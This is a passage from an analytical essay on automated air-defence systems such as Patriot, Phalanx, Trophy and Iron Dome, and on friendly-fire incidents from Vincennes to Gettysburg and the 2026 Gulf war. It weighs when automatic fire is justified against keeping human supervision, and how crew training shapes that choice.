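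An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He believed the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. The extra check meant that a routine order now gave permission to fire, and its designers had relied on someone remembering that under pressure.

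In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The panel blamed the friendly-fire losses on a complicated chain of failures. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, batteries had weak links with other radars and headquarters, and the largely automatic procedures were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

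Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days when Patriot engaged those nine missiles. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, which is one mistake for every 20,500 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. If it had engaged 900 missiles and made the same two mistakes, they would have been about 0.2% of its engagements. A commander judging an automatic mode therefore needs to consider the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft, which can change within a day, as well as how accurately the mode classifies objects.

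### Hawley's crews and the Army's remedies

The faults were known before the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automation. He says a senior warrant officer who investigated the 2003 losses later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

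The Army had reduced crews' training and experience after 1991, even though their job had become harder. Its own board criticised the "rote drills" that taught operators to follow procedures. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, like Bainbridge, thinks people cannot be expected to do this reliably. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

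The quickest remedy came after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made the defence safer for friendly aircraft but took away most of its use, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission. Hawley thinks it was luck that Iraq fired no more of them.

In its briefing, the Army recommended operating the system manually. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Board also wanted a robust fix for the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight to engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the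 computer's classifications. But the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes.

The equipment has changed more than the operators' careers have. American forces have moved to a newer identification system called Mode 5, and the Army has developed a network that lets batteries use data from other radars. The panel had expected Patriot to get a better picture by merging with a system called MEADS by about 2015, but the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS. Hawley's account is personal and now nine years old, so it can't establish how well today's crews are trained. It does explain why giving operators more control can fail as a remedy, because an operator who has seen only a few hard cases has little basis for overruling the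 machine, even if the rules allow it.

### Guns, tanks and rockets

Some attacks happen too fast for crews to check a target again. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its automatic Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds. The ship's longer-range defences had not stopped the missile, so the gun was nearly the ship's last protection.

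The same type of gun fired at the wrong target in the 1991 Gulf War. When Iraq fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, the ship released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. A Phalanx in an automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff and hit Missouri with four rounds. Nobody died, but rounds that miss or pass through their target keep going and can hit something else. On the Stark, by contrast, the gun was on standby and did not fire, although the ship's own structure might have blocked its shot anyway.

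Trophy, an Israeli system for tanks, detects an incoming rocket or missile and destroys it just before impact. It first intercepted a weapon in combat in March 2011, and Israel reported that no tank fitted with it was lost to rockets or missiles in the 2014 Gaza war. The system was less useful in October 2023, when Hamas drones dropped explosives on tanks from above, because its designers had concentrated on weapons fired from the side. Soldiers on foot also have to stay clear of it.

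Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, has more time than some other defences and filters threats more usefully. It calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, so its operators have fewer threats to handle and it uses fewer interceptors. This filter reduces overload because the system can predict a rocket's path well. Israel's military says Iron Dome stops about 90% of the rockets it engages, though some independent physicists have disputed similar claims in the past.

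Iron Dome has mistakenly fired at objects that resembled rockets. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun bullets from Gaza, and during the fighting of May 2021 it shot down an Israeli drone. These errors wasted money and ammunition but killed no aircrew, since the aircraft was a drone. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets within hours, and some got through. Faster decisions would have helped little once launchers ran short of interceptors.

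### The Red Sea, Ukraine and the Gulf

From October 2023, US warships defended themselves and merchant ships against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen. The Associated Press reported in June 2024 that crews sometimes had only seconds to confirm a launch, consult other ships and open fire. By January 2025, the Navy said its ships had fired about 200 air-defence missiles of their two main types and 160 shells from their larger guns, and it acknowledged no hits on its ships. The combination of crews and machines worked, but it is unclear how much each contributed because the Navy has not published how many of these engagements used automatic modes.

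During the campaign, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a mistake much like that of Vincennes. It took two F/A-18s returning to their carrier for enemy missiles and fired at both. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available. They criticised his poor awareness of the situation, weak support from his crew and insufficient training with the rest of the carrier group. The German frigate Hessen had made a similar mistake that February, when it fired two missiles at an American drone, but both missed because of technical faults.

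In Ukraine, the time defenders have to respond varies greatly with the weapon. In May 2023, a Patriot battery shot down a Russian Kinzhal, a ballistic missile so fast that it leaves little time for discussion. A long-range attack drone flying at 180 km/h takes more than half an hour to cover 100 km. Against drones, Ukraine therefore relies largely on people who track them across the country and direct gun crews, aircraft and small interceptor drones towards them. When Russia launched 728 drones on the night of 9 July 2025, Ukraine's air force said that it shot down 296 and that another 415 were jammed or disappeared from radar. Jamming suits crowded airspace because jamming a friendly aircraft by mistake rarely destroys it.

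Air defences on alert for drones and missiles still endanger airliners. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. It crashed, killing 38 people, and President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. In January 2020, Iran was expecting an American attack when it shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. Iranian officials said the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Closing the airport that night would have protected the passengers far better than giving the operator a few more seconds.

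The 2026 war brought the same problems to the Gulf states. On 1 March, the second day of the war, the United Arab Emirates said it had destroyed 152 of 165 ballistic missiles and 506 of 541 drones launched at it. By the government's own figures, 35 drones got through, so a high success rate can still leave people exposed. On the same day, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait.

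Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but some press reports said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired. If so, the incident is evidence about identification and coordination under pressure, but provides little evidence about automatic batteries on the ground.

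### Where automatic fire was needed

Public records make it hard to calculate how often these systems are right. Governments have reasons to announce interceptions, and debris doesn't always show whether a missile was destroyed or missed. President George H. W. Bush said in February 1991 that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi missiles. Congress's auditors later found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements. The 2003 figures are more reliable because other sensors confirmed eight of the nine reported interceptions.

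Mistakes can disappear in the same way. After destroying Flight 655, the crew of the Vincennes reported a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet, and Crowe repeated much of this in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the plane was diving, travelling faster than 500 mph and outside its normal corridor, and all three claims were wrong. Investigators corrected them using the tapes, which they had to examine because an airliner was missing. Avoided errors leave even less trace, and Carlson's correct judgement on the Sides is known only because another ship's crew misjudged the same aircraft.

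With those gaps in mind, the cases divide mainly by the time available and by what else was in the sky.

| Case | How the decision was made | Time available | What the situation called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy on tanks | Automatically, once switched on | Under a second for close shots | Automatic fire |
| Gravely's last-ditch defence, 2024 | With an automatic gun, exact mode unpublished | Five or six seconds from a mile away | Automatic fire |
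| Patriot against missiles, 2003 | Largely automatically | Too little to manage each step by hand | Automatic fire with expert supervision |
| Iron Dome against rockets | By software that selects, with operators supervising | Usually tens of seconds | Supervision |
| Long-range drones over Ukraine | Mostly by people | Often many minutes | Human approval or supervision |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Automatically, after an order to ready the launchers | Short, but enough for a second look | Slower fire |
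| Vincennes, 1988 | By the captain | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Slower fire and a check of the altitude |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | By the captain | Exact time unpublished | Slower fire and better identification |

Automatic fire was most clearly justified where an attack left only seconds to respond and the defence covered a small space. It is also justified for Patriot when many missiles are coming, and Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that too much human interference could then lose the battle. But Patriot defends a much larger area, where friendly aircraft also fly. A unit will spend part of the war in the wrong mode if it can't switch modes quickly or its crew doesn't know which mode is on.

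The table doesn't show the risk of waiting to fire. A captain who waits for certainty may wait too long, as the Stark's crew learned, and an aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked Vincennes. Even so, the most useful check on Vincennes, reading the aircraft's altitude, would have taken only a few seconds. According to Crowe, the inquiry put the time between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire at only 20 to 30 seconds, but that was long enough for the adviser to glance at the console in front of him.
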